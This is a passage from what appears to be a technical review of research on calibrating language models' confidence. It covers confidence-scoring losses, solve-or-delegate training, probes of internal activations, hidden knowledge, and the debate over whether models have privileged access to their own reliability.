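A more direct way to deal with untried confidences is to score all of them. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, have the model answer a question and then read the probability it assigns to each confidence from 0% to 100%. If qᵢ is the probability of stating i%, the loss is

Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

The loss compares every possible confidence with the same grade, including confidences the model would almost never write. This removes the randomness of sampling confidences. Because the loss applies only to the confidence, it does not reward deliberate errors. The grades are still noisy, so detecting a ten-point error at p = 0.6 takes about 96 outcomes.

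Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA. On new questions from the same dataset, ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral 8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B. They also report AUROC gains of up to 14.4% over the best competing method.

The loss may have helped Qwen less because it still pushes each confidence value only in proportion to its probability, qᵢ. A value that starts with a probability of 0.001 therefore becomes more likely very slowly, even if it would be much more accurate. Supervised training on examples that use the whole confidence scale can raise these low probabilities first. Wang and colleagues' earlier experiment on Qwen3-8B supports this approach, since reinforcement learning began to improve discrimination only after such training.

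## When the model's abilities or the questions change

Supervised training teaches a model confidence using labels that record how well it did before training. The model uses the same weights to judge a question and to solve it, so training can change its abilities and make the labels out of date. The model may then learn to turn down problems it can now solve, or to accept problems it no longer can.

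Rewarding the model on freshly graded answers avoids outdated labels, but its confidence has to keep up with its changing accuracy. Suppose that at every checkpoint, training removes a quarter of the gap between average confidence and accuracy, while accuracy moves one point further away. Once the gap is down to four points, training removes one point and the change in accuracy adds it back, so calibration stays level until accuracy stops changing. A gap that small barely affects the Brier reward, so this kind of plateau would show up mainly in ECE.

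A change in ability can also improve a calibration curve without improving self-knowledge. When Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for correctness alone, its ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.54 to 0.50. The model's stated confidence was still near 100%, but its accuracy had risen from 39.7% to 63.0%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy was smaller.

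### Testing a model against its current abilities

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, measured both changes at once. Their models choose, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger model. The experiment has four steps:

1. The untrained model answers each training question five times. In mathematics, one right answer is enough for the label "solve". Science questions are multiple choice and easier to guess, so they need three. All other questions get the label "delegate".
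2. Training teaches the model to make the choice that matches the label.
3. The trained model answers each test question five times, which produces new labels.
4. Yang and colleagues compare the model's choices with the new labels, and its accuracy with its accuracy before training.

The mathematics label is lenient because a question is labelled "solve" if the model gets it right at least once in five attempts. A question that the model gets right 20% of the time therefore has a 67% chance of that label (1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67). This trains the model to predict whether any of five attempts would succeed, rather than whether its next answer will be right.

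Yang and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and two OLMo2 models. The mathematics questions, 2,260 for training and 490 for testing, range from school exercises to AIME competition problems. In the reinforcement learning runs, the model writes a short analysis and then its choice, and receives a reward of +1 if the choice matches the original label and −1 if it doesn't. The simplest supervised version trains the model to write only the label. Two others add a rationale, written either by the model itself or by a much larger one.

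The main score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two decisions, solving and delegating. The F1 for each decision is twice the number of times the model made it correctly, divided by the sum of the number of questions for which it was correct and the number for which the model chose it. Suppose a model could solve 60 of 100 questions. It chooses to solve 70, including 50 that it can solve, and delegates 30, including 20 that it can't. Its F1 is 100/130 = 0.77 for solving and 40/70 = 0.57 for delegating, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.67. A model that chose to solve everything would get 0.75 for solving and zero for delegating, or 0.38 overall, so a model can't score well by always making the same decision.

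The table shows the results on mathematics. "Ability kept" is accuracy after training as a percentage of accuracy before it.

| Model | Macro-F1, untrained | Macro-F1, label-only | Ability kept, label-only (%) | Macro-F1, reinforcement learning | Ability kept, reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 | 0.40 | 10.5 | 0.80 | 98.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.41 | 13.3 | 0.80 | 100.7 |
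| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.76 | 89.2 | 0.77 | 101.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.51 | 0.73 | 84.3 | 0.75 | 100.9 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.74 | 0.30 | 2.1 | 0.89 | 101.9 |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.67 | 0.28 | 3.0 | 0.89 | 100.8 |

On average, the models kept 33.7% of their mathematical ability after label-only training and 100.8% after reinforcement learning. After label-only training, four of the six models lost most of their ability, but the two largest Qwen3 models kept more than 80% and judged themselves almost as well as after reinforcement learning. Training on one-word replies may have taught the other four models to stop reasoning, since both kinds of training with rationales kept far more ability on average.

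Old labels can give a misleading picture of progress, as Qwen3-4B's training on science questions shows. During label-only training, its choices increasingly agreed with the original labels, but its accuracy collapsed after the first of three passes through the data, and its score against new labels fell. With reinforcement learning, its scores against the original and new labels rose together.

Loss of ability doesn't fully explain reinforcement learning's advantage. Yang and colleagues also tried several forms of supervised training designed to protect the solver. One was LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. It kept about 99% of Qwen3-1.7B's mathematical ability and all of Qwen3-4B's, but macro-F1 was only 0.73 and 0.62. In the same comparison, reinforcement learning scored 0.84 and 0.85, and a probe on the untrained model scored about 0.70.

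These scores can help decide which questions to delegate to a larger model. Qwen3-4B alone answered 69% of the mathematics questions correctly, and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters answered 86% correctly. When the small model delegated 73 questions to the larger one, accuracy reached 80%. Delegating 73 random questions would have given 72%.

### How far the target moved

A model's average accuracy can stay level while it learns to answer some questions and loses the ability to answer others. Yang and colleagues therefore compared individual labels before and after reinforcement learning for the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, on mathematics and coding. On average, 4.5% of the labels changed.

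Some labels would change even if the model didn't, because five attempts are a small sample. Two sets of five attempts give different labels 44% of the time for a question with a pass rate of 20%, but almost never for one with a pass rate of 90%. Using 32 attempts per question, Yang and colleagues estimated that 5.4% of labels would change even with an unchanged model. The observed changes are therefore no larger than sampling noise, although the test could have missed a real shift of two or three percentage points.

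The target barely moved in these runs, so that movement can't explain why Qwen3-4B stopped at a macro-F1 of 0.80 on mathematics. Noisy labels aren't the main reason either. Two sets of labels for that model disagree on about 4.3% of the questions, and a judge with access to every pass rate would be wrong on no more than that, while the trained model was wrong on 12.2%.

The result doesn't extend to training that also rewards correct answers, such as RLCR. Yang and colleagues rewarded only the choice and penalised the model for drifting from its starting point. RLCR raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 39.7% to 62.1%, so the model's confidence had to adjust to a much larger change.

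### A flat run that a warm-up fixed

Before training, the Qwen3 models choose to solve nearly every question. A model can't learn from identical choices because they earn identical rewards, so Yang and colleagues began with a warm-up on questions that the untrained model chose to solve in some of its 16 replies but not in others. In mathematics, 544 of the 2,260 training questions met this condition for the smallest Qwen3 model, but only 148 did for the largest.

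Without the warm-up, Qwen3-8B chose to solve 484 of the 490 test questions, and its macro-F1 was 0.49, the same as before training. With the warm-up, it delegated 64 questions and scored 0.77. Qwen3-4B scored 0.70 without the warm-up and 0.80 with it. The reward was the same in both versions, so Qwen3-8B failed to improve because its choices weren't varied enough, not because it had reached a limit on what it could learn. The OLMo2 models already made varied choices and trained without a warm-up.

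The warm-up also changed the mix of questions. Depending on the model, between 62% and 70% of the selected questions had the label "delegate", compared with 20% to 34% of the full training set. Some of the benefit may come from this shift, which makes delegating the right choice more often early on. But the selection isn't enough by itself, because supervised training on the same sequence of questions reached only 0.69 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.71 for Qwen3-4B.

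### RLCR on new questions

A change in the questions can undo calibration even if the model's abilities stay the same. Damani and colleagues tested their HotpotQA model on six other datasets, covering trivia, obscure facts, common sense, graduate-level science and two levels of mathematics. The model could still rank its answers by how likely they were to be correct, with an average AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.69 on HotpotQA. But its confidence matched its accuracy much less closely, with an average ECE of 0.21 compared with 0.03.

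Rescaling could correct the level, but that takes graded answers from the new dataset, and the next dataset may need a different correction.

Some of the error can be detected without grading the answers. Damani and colleagues had the model answer each question several times and added up its average confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total shouldn't exceed 1. The totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but rose above it on new datasets, which means the model was overconfident there.

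The ranking didn't carry over equally well in every run.

| Model and training questions | AUROC, same task | AUROC, other datasets | ECE, same task | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| OLMo2-7B, HotpotQA | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

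After training on mathematics, both ranking and level got worse on other subjects. Qwen3-8B did better on the new datasets by both measures. Wrong answers are easier to spot in some datasets than in others, so a higher AUROC on another dataset doesn't mean that the model knows more about itself there. Comparing the trained model with the untrained one is more informative. Training raised Qwen3-8B's AUROC by only 0.05 on HotpotQA, but by 0.12 on the other datasets, from 0.59 to 0.71. Training for correctness alone accounts for 0.03 of the 0.12. A curve drawn only from HotpotQA questions would have looked nearly flat, despite the larger improvement on the other datasets.

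### Whether a moving target helps

During RLCR training, the model has to keep adjusting its confidence as it gets better at the task. Damani and colleagues suggest that this could make what it learns more robust. They offer two other explanations for the good results on new datasets: the model reasons about its uncertainty in writing, and it uses the same internal representations to solve questions and to judge its answers.

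The nearest comparison is with classifiers trained on the replies of a finished solver, whose abilities no longer changed. On HotpotQA, the better of two such classifiers had an AUROC of 0.66, close to RLCR's 0.69, but it had only 0.58 on the other datasets. Applying a calibration reward to the finished solver's stated confidence gave 0.57 on the other datasets. Both results are consistent with a benefit from training while the solver's abilities are still changing. But the classifiers were separate models that read replies without any written analysis of uncertainty, and the finished solver started with almost uniformly high confidence. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

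The written analysis seems to help on the other datasets, as it did on HotpotQA. Without it, the RLCR model's ECE on them rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Damani and colleagues ran no experiment that changed only whether the solver kept improving. Transfer doesn't require a model's abilities to change during training, though, because Yang and colleagues' models also transferred to new subjects and their abilities hardly changed.

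### Transfer between mathematics, science and coding

The table shows macro-F1 for the two Qwen3 models that Yang and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning on one subject at a time and tested across subjects.

| Test questions | Training questions | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | None | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics | Science | 0.79 | 0.78 |
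| Science | None | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Science | Science | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Science | Mathematics | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Coding | None | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Coding | Mathematics | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Coding | Science | 0.58 | 0.63 |

For both models, training on science worked almost as well on mathematics questions as training on mathematics did. Qwen3-4B lost more than half of the improvement when it was trained on mathematics and tested on science.

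An untrained model that almost never delegates has a low macro-F1, so delegating more often can raise the score even if the model delegates the wrong questions. Yang and colleagues tested for this on the 722 coding problems by shuffling each model's delegation choices among problems from the same source. The real choices scored far better than the shuffled ones, so the models had learned something about individual problems. A comparison with an unrelated model also suggests that the choices reflect more than general difficulty.

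As with RLCR, the model's overall level of confidence carried over less well than its ranking of problems. After training on mathematics, Qwen3-4B solved 72% of the coding problems it chose to attempt and would have solved 20% of those it delegated. But it attempted 92% of the problems, when it would have solved only 68% by attempting them all. This is partly because the lenient label used in the mathematics training taught the model to attempt questions it rarely gets right.

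On Omni-MATH, a separate set of mathematics problems with difficulty ratings, the same model attempted 90.7% of the easiest problems and 5.8% of the hardest. Its macro-F1 was 0.67, compared with 0.80 on its usual test, so it still made many wrong choices about which problems to attempt, even though it attempted far fewer of the hard ones.

### Whether larger models do better

Larger models did not reach higher scores in Yang and colleagues' experiment, though they should have if the plateau came from a lack of capacity. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, macro-F1 on mathematics was 0.80, 0.80, 0.77 and 0.75, and on science it fell from 0.67 to 0.57.

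Larger models also face a different test, so the decline doesn't show that self-knowledge gets worse with size. They can solve more of the questions, so fewer belong in the "delegate" category, and each mistake in that category has a larger effect on its F1 score. A model that recognises 70% of the questions it can't solve and 90% of those it can would have a macro-F1 of 0.81 if 34% of the questions belonged in the "delegate" category, and 0.79 if 20% did. Those two percentages are the ends of the range in the training data. The smaller share of "delegate" questions could therefore account for about 0.02 of the 0.05 decline on mathematics.

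The mathematics questions come from three sources, and a model can score well by attempting school exercises and delegating competition problems, without judging individual questions. Yang and colleagues measured this by shuffling each model's choices within each source.

| Model | Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 after shuffling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
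| Qwen3-8B | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.03 |

The shuffled score falls with size in the Qwen3 family too, so the decline may have more to do with the sources than with individual questions. In that family, the part of the score that depends on individual questions shows no steady trend and is smallest for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The OLMo2 models have the highest scores but the smallest differences between actual and shuffled scores, so most of their success comes from telling the sources apart.

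The decline is also no larger than the effect of changing the training setup. In the separate comparison with LoRA, the two smallest Qwen3 models scored 0.84 and 0.85 instead of 0.80. The evidence therefore shows neither an improvement with size nor a reliable decline.

### Newer models and longer tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether more capable Llama, GPT and Claude models are better at predicting their own success, without any extra training. They asked each model how likely it was to solve each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. They switched off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task before giving its estimate. Every model was overconfident, though most could separate the tasks they would solve from the rest better than chance. This ability, measured by AUROC, improved with general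 capability only among the Claude models, most of which still scored lower than several Llama and GPT models.

In a second experiment, the models received nine job offers in a row, each paying a dollar for a solved task and costing a dollar for a failed one. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them, and let it see its earlier results. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half the offers, and its profits rose. Its AUROC didn't improve, so it had become more cautious without getting better at telling which tasks it could solve. Even after repeated failures, every model's average predicted chance of success stayed above the true rate of 50%.

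More information about a task doesn't reliably help either. Barkan and colleagues also had ten models work on 499 software problems and state their confidence after every action. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked. For the Claude Sonnet models, AUROC rose early in the task and then fell below its starting value, because confidence rose quickly on tasks that ended in success but later rose gradually on those that ended in failure too. The reasoning models did no better than the others. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that confidence instead fell during tasks, but it fell about equally in successes and failures, so the change gave little information about the outcome.

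Harder questions make overconfidence worse when confidence falls by less than accuracy. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared predicted and actual success on two sets of tasks that models carry out in a computer terminal. On the easier set, GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder set, all three predicted less success, but the gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points. Model size alone doesn't explain the differences, because Tmax-9B's gaps were closer to those of the larger GLM-5.2 than to those of Qwen3.5-9B.

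Frontier models are overconfident on mathematics too. Yang and colleagues let models they had not trained, including the GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 families, choose between solving each question and delegating it. Every model chose to solve more questions than it answered correctly.

Some calibration figures for frontier models come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. The *Humanity's Last Exam* page on Kris Yotam's wiki reproduces results that it credits to Scale AI and dates to 18 February 2026. These second-hand figures cover calibration error but not discrimination. The last column is the error a model would have if it claimed to be certain of every answer, which equals its share of wrong answers.

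| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Error with constant certainty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 92 |

Gemini has nearly the same calibration error as GPT-5 Pro because it answered many more questions correctly. Its error was barely lower than if it had claimed 100% confidence in every answer, while GPT-5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each had errors about 20 points lower than they would have had that way. Wrong answer keys may inflate all of these errors. According to the same page, FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect.

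Accuracy on the exam has risen since February. *All evaluations*, from Artificial Analysis, lists 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 54.9% for Claude Opus 5. At that accuracy, a model that reported 100% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of about 45%, lower than any in the table, so a lower calibration error for these models would not by itself show better self-knowledge.

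## What a model can know about its own reliability

Whatever the reward, training cannot make a model's confidence more accurate than its information allows. A model's self-knowledge is limited by a lack of information about which of its answers are wrong, not by ignorance of the subject itself. A model can know little about a subject and still recognize that its answers about it are likely to be wrong.

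A model can know more than another and still have less self-knowledge. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions. The first knows half the answers and guesses the rest, always wrongly. If it states 100% confidence in the answers it knows and 0% in its guesses, its Brier score is 0 and its AUROC is 1, although its accuracy is only 50%. The second has learned an answer to every question, but ten of those answers are false. They came from sources that looked as reliable as the others, and the model recalls them just as readily. Its best option is to state 90% every time, which gives perfect calibration, a Brier score of 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.50. Training on graded answers could correct those ten beliefs, but it would not help the model spot other false beliefs of this kind.

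In *From Sampling to Cognition*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers from Llama-3-8B to each question in a trivia set. On some of the questions it never got right, the model gave scattered wrong answers. On others, which the paper calls "stably wrong", it kept giving the same wrong answer. Checking whether the answers agree reveals the scattered errors, but it makes the stable ones look like well-known facts.

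When all ten of the model's answers to a question are wrong, the paper's method trains it to state 25% confidence if the answers are identical and 0% if they are all different. Compared with training towards the pass rate, this method raised AUROC from 0.61 to 0.64 on Llama-3-8B and from 0.70 to 0.73 on Mistral-7B. It may be easier for a model to learn how consistently it gives an answer than whether a consistent answer is false. But the method also changes the target for questions that the model sometimes gets right, so the gain may have another cause.

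### Where information about errors can come from

Several kinds of evidence can help a model, or an outside predictor, judge an answer:

- The wording and subject of a question indicate how hard it is for models in general.
- Familiarity indicates whether the model has met the subject often, although it can mislead when the model half-remembers a fact.
- Agreement across attempts shows how strongly the model favours one answer.
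- The reasoning that the model has just written may contain a gap, a contradiction or a doubtful step.
- Internal activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text, may hold any of this evidence without the model putting it into words.

These sources of information overlap. Yang and colleagues trained models to choose between solving a question and delegating it, and compared several of these sources for Qwen3-4B on mathematics. Methods that read only the question and needed no training reached a macro-F1 of at most 0.57. The lowest token probability in a single answer gave 0.76, and agreement among five answers gave 0.78. The trained model scored 0.80 before writing any answer, so training let it get about as much from the question as the other methods got from sampled answers. However, much of that score came from telling apart the three datasets the questions came from,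 and a question's dataset is unusually easy to identify from the question itself.

### Different readouts of the same model

Damani and colleagues trained a model for correctness on HotpotQA, then tried several ways of predicting which of its answers were right. One is a linear probe that reads the model's final-layer activations. Two others are classifiers, separate models that read the full reply and differ only in their training loss. Another is answer probability, the average probability that the model gave to the tokens in its final answer.

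| Readout | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Classifier, logarithmic loss | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Classifier, Brier loss | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| Answer probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The model held information about its errors that the probe almost entirely missed. A language model computes its token probabilities from its final-layer activations, so the information behind answer probability's 0.72 must have passed through the layer that the probe read. The probe may have missed it because it was at a different position in the text, or because a linear rule could not extract it.

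A model's answer probabilities can also contain useful information that its users cannot easily see. The model was right 63% of the time, so an ECE of 0.36 means that its average answer probability was about 99%. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so it assigns that answer a very high probability when writing it out. The ranking therefore depends largely on small differences between values close to 100%.

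RLCR's AUROC of 0.69 on the same questions is slightly lower than answer probability's, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.016, so the difference could be noise. The two figures also come from different models, which gave different answers. On the other datasets, RLCR's AUROC of 0.68 was clearly higher than answer probability's 0.60, so the best readout on one dataset may not be the best on others.

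A probe can also underestimate what training will achieve. On mathematics, the probes and small adapters that Yang and colleagues tested scored 0.62 to 0.73, against 0.84 to 0.85 for reinforcement learning on all the weights. The gap on science was similar, at 0.51 to 0.56 against 0.66 to 0.67. A version of the trained model that gave its decision before its analysis did about equally well in three settings, so writing the analysis first probably doesn't explain the gap. Yang and colleagues suggest that the adapters had too little capacity.

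Another possible reason is that a probe can use only what the untrained model already computes, while training can change that computation. Some of the gap may come from the probe's threshold for delegating, which affects macro-F1 but not AUROC. In either case, the probe's score of about 0.70 on mathematics was not the limit, and readouts in general give only a lower bound on the information available.

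### Predicting success from the question alone

Probes can find some information about correctness before a model writes anything. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded the activations of six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, at the last token of each question. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and took the difference:

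w = μ_right − μ_wrong

A new question with activations h gets the score (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖, where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. A higher score predicts a right answer. Training the probe on 160 questions gave robust results, and training it on 2,560 worked as well as using the full set of nearly 50,000.

They trained the probe on trivia and then tested it on other subjects. For comparison, they trained an outside predictor that saw only a numerical representation of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model. The table shows the average AUROC across the six models.

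| Test questions | Probe | Outside predictor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The outside predictor did slightly better on trivia, which means much of what makes a trivia question hard is visible in its text. It did worse on the other factual sets and failed on simple arithmetic. Stated confidence was usually the weakest of the three, but on simple arithmetic Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence reached 0.91, compared with 0.84 for the probe.

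The probe seems to measure something like familiarity. Among Mistral 7B's correct answers about birth years, those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. But its answer for A. A. Milne also scored very high, even though it gave 1892 instead of 1882. When models replied that they didn't know, the scores were usually at the bottom of the range.

None of the methods predicted success on GSM8K well. One reason may be that the probe reads the question before the model has started the calculation, where it could still make mistakes. But probes trained and tested on the same dataset gave decent results, so the failure is partly due to poor transfer from trivia. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found that the directions learned from the smaller datasets were mostly unrelated to each other. Some apparently picked up cues specific to one dataset rather than correctness in general.

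### Hidden knowledge

A model can also hold information about the right answer that it fails to use when it replies. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) call this hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out*. They score possible answers to each question, pair every right answer with every wrong one, and calculate the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. Hidden knowledge exists if this share is higher for a score based on the model's internal computations than for any score based on its output probabilities.

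Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model wrote 1,000 answers per question, and the researchers added the correct answer if it was missing. A linear probe computed the internal score from the question and one candidate answer.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows Gemma 2 9B's scores for six answers. The middle column is the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

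| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The probability of writing each answer ranks three pairs correctly, the probability of "True" ranks five, and the probe ranks all eight. If Gemma answers "BMW", its activations contain evidence that the answer is wrong, even though "BMW" is by far its most likely reply.

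Across questions, the probe ranked answers 40% better, in relative terms, than the best output-based score. The advantage was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap* similarly found that, on multiple-choice tests, probes trained to identify the correct option were more accurate than the models' own choices.

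Results from these probes need careful interpretation, because a probe can learn to use information that the model itself does not use. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained a new probe for each dataset. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on labelled answers to other questions, but the output-based scores had no such training, so part of the gap between them may come from the extra training. Gekhman and colleagues also left stated confidence out of the comparison because it did poorly in early tests.

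Ranking the answers to one question is also different from predicting which questions the model will get wrong. Suppose a probe scores the right answer to one question 0.9 and the wrong answer 0.8, and scores the right answer to another question 0.4 and the wrong answer 0.3. It ranks both pairs correctly. But if the model gets the first question wrong and the second right, its wrong answer scores 0.8 and its right answer 0.4, so the probe's AUROC across the two questions is zero.

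### The dispute over privileged access

Researchers disagree about whether models have privileged access, meaning knowledge about themselves that an outside observer could not learn from their behaviour.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, argue that language models can learn about themselves by introspection. They trained models to predict properties of their own replies without writing the replies first. For example, a model might be asked for the second character of the word it would use to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first and tested both on new kinds of prompt.

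Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did (49.4% against 36.6%), so a difference in general ability cannot explain both results. With more data, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, still below Llama's 48.5%.

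In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any questions about itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. The researchers suggest that the model internally simulates its reply and then works out the property it was asked about. This would also explain why the models failed to predict features of long replies, such as the main character of a story. The advantage disappeared on some short tasks too. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama itself at predicting whether Llama would change its answer under pressure (76.5% against 74.5%).

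Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that comparing two different models is a poor test of self-knowledge. A model's predictions may fit its own behaviour best only because no other model in the experiment resembles it closely. They therefore tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random seed used for training.

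For pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, Song and colleagues measured which sentence a model gave the higher probability and which it preferred when asked. If models have privileged access to their own probabilities, a model's replies should match those probabilities better than they match a near-identical model's. Replies matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched the model's own probabilities no better than those of a near-identical model. The correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A simpler test, in which models chose the next word of a text, also showed no evidence of privileged access.

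The two sets of results are more compatible than their titles suggest. Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues' models did little better than always guessing the most common response before such training. Neither paper therefore gives much evidence of privileged access in models without this training. It is still unclear whether a trained model would predict itself better than a near-identical model could. The changed-behaviour experiment comes closest to testing this, since it uses two closely related versions of GPT-4o, but it does not train one version to predict the other. Song and colleagues acknowledge that other settings, such as larger closed models, could show privileged access.

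### Predicting correctness

Both papers test how well models predict their own behaviour or preferences, which is different from predicting whether an answer is right. Binder and colleagues note that correctness depends on a fact about the world that the model cannot access directly. A model could correctly predict that it will answer "BMW" and still fail to predict that this answer is wrong.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) supports the sceptics on correctness. It trained a language model to predict when many different models would be right. This predictor did no worse on other models than on itself, and it outperformed models trained to predict only their own correctness. The paper concludes that models have little self-knowledge that helps with this task. The first result is more direct evidence for this than the second, because a predictor trained on many models may outperform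 the others because it saw more varied examples.

Yang and colleagues found that their trained models' choices reflected something specific to each model. They compared each model's choices on 722 coding problems with its own pass rate and that of OLMoE-1B-7B, a small model from another family, using 32 attempts per problem for each pass rate. Because problems that are hard for one model are often hard for another, they used partial correlations, which measure how closely the choices follow one pass rate after removing the influence of the other.

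| Model and training subject | Correlation with own pass rate | Correlation with OLMoE's pass rate | Macro-F1, model's choices | Macro-F1, OLMoE rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 0.256 | 0.093 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science | 0.224 | 0.067 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 0.280 | 0.042 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 0.322 | 0.063 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

The OLMoE rule delegates the problems that OLMoE solves least often, and it delegates as many as the trained model does. The rule did worse than the trained model in every case, even though it used 32 graded solutions per problem and the trained model was given only the problem.

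The choices therefore reflect more than general difficulty, but the correlations are modest. A partial correlation of 0.322 accounts for about 10% of the remaining variation in the choices. OLMoE is also an easy comparison by Song and colleagues' standard, because another Qwen model would probably succeed and fail on more of the same problems.

Information specific to a model is not necessarily privileged. Training a model on labels from its own attempts could teach it what kinds of problem it tends to solve, but an outside model might learn the same from those labels. The trained models had seen no coding problems during this training, so a simple list of problem types is less likely to explain the result. However, the experiment included no outside model trained on the same labels.

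Swapping the trained models gave a similar result at a coarser level. When the version trained for Qwen3-1.7B decided which problems that model should attempt, the share attempted was within 0.3 percentage points of the share the model could solve, but it was 11 points too high when the version trained for Qwen3-8B decided for the smaller model. This shows that the models learned roughly how often they succeed, but not that either could identify its own errors better than an observer could.

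### What each position implies for a ceiling

If models have privileged access to information about their errors, a model could eventually do better than any outside predictor that sees only its questions, replies and grades. A model that plateaued at the outside predictor's level could then still improve. The remaining problem would be getting the model to use information it already has, or to compute it when asked. Hidden knowledge suggests that such information exists for some questions, although an outside probe with access to the activations can read it too.

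Without privileged access to its own workings, a model can judge its reliability no better than an observer with the same evidence and ability. Its self-knowledge could still improve with more graded examples, including examples from other models, but training the model itself would have no special benefit. A separate predictor could do the same job without risking the model's other abilities.

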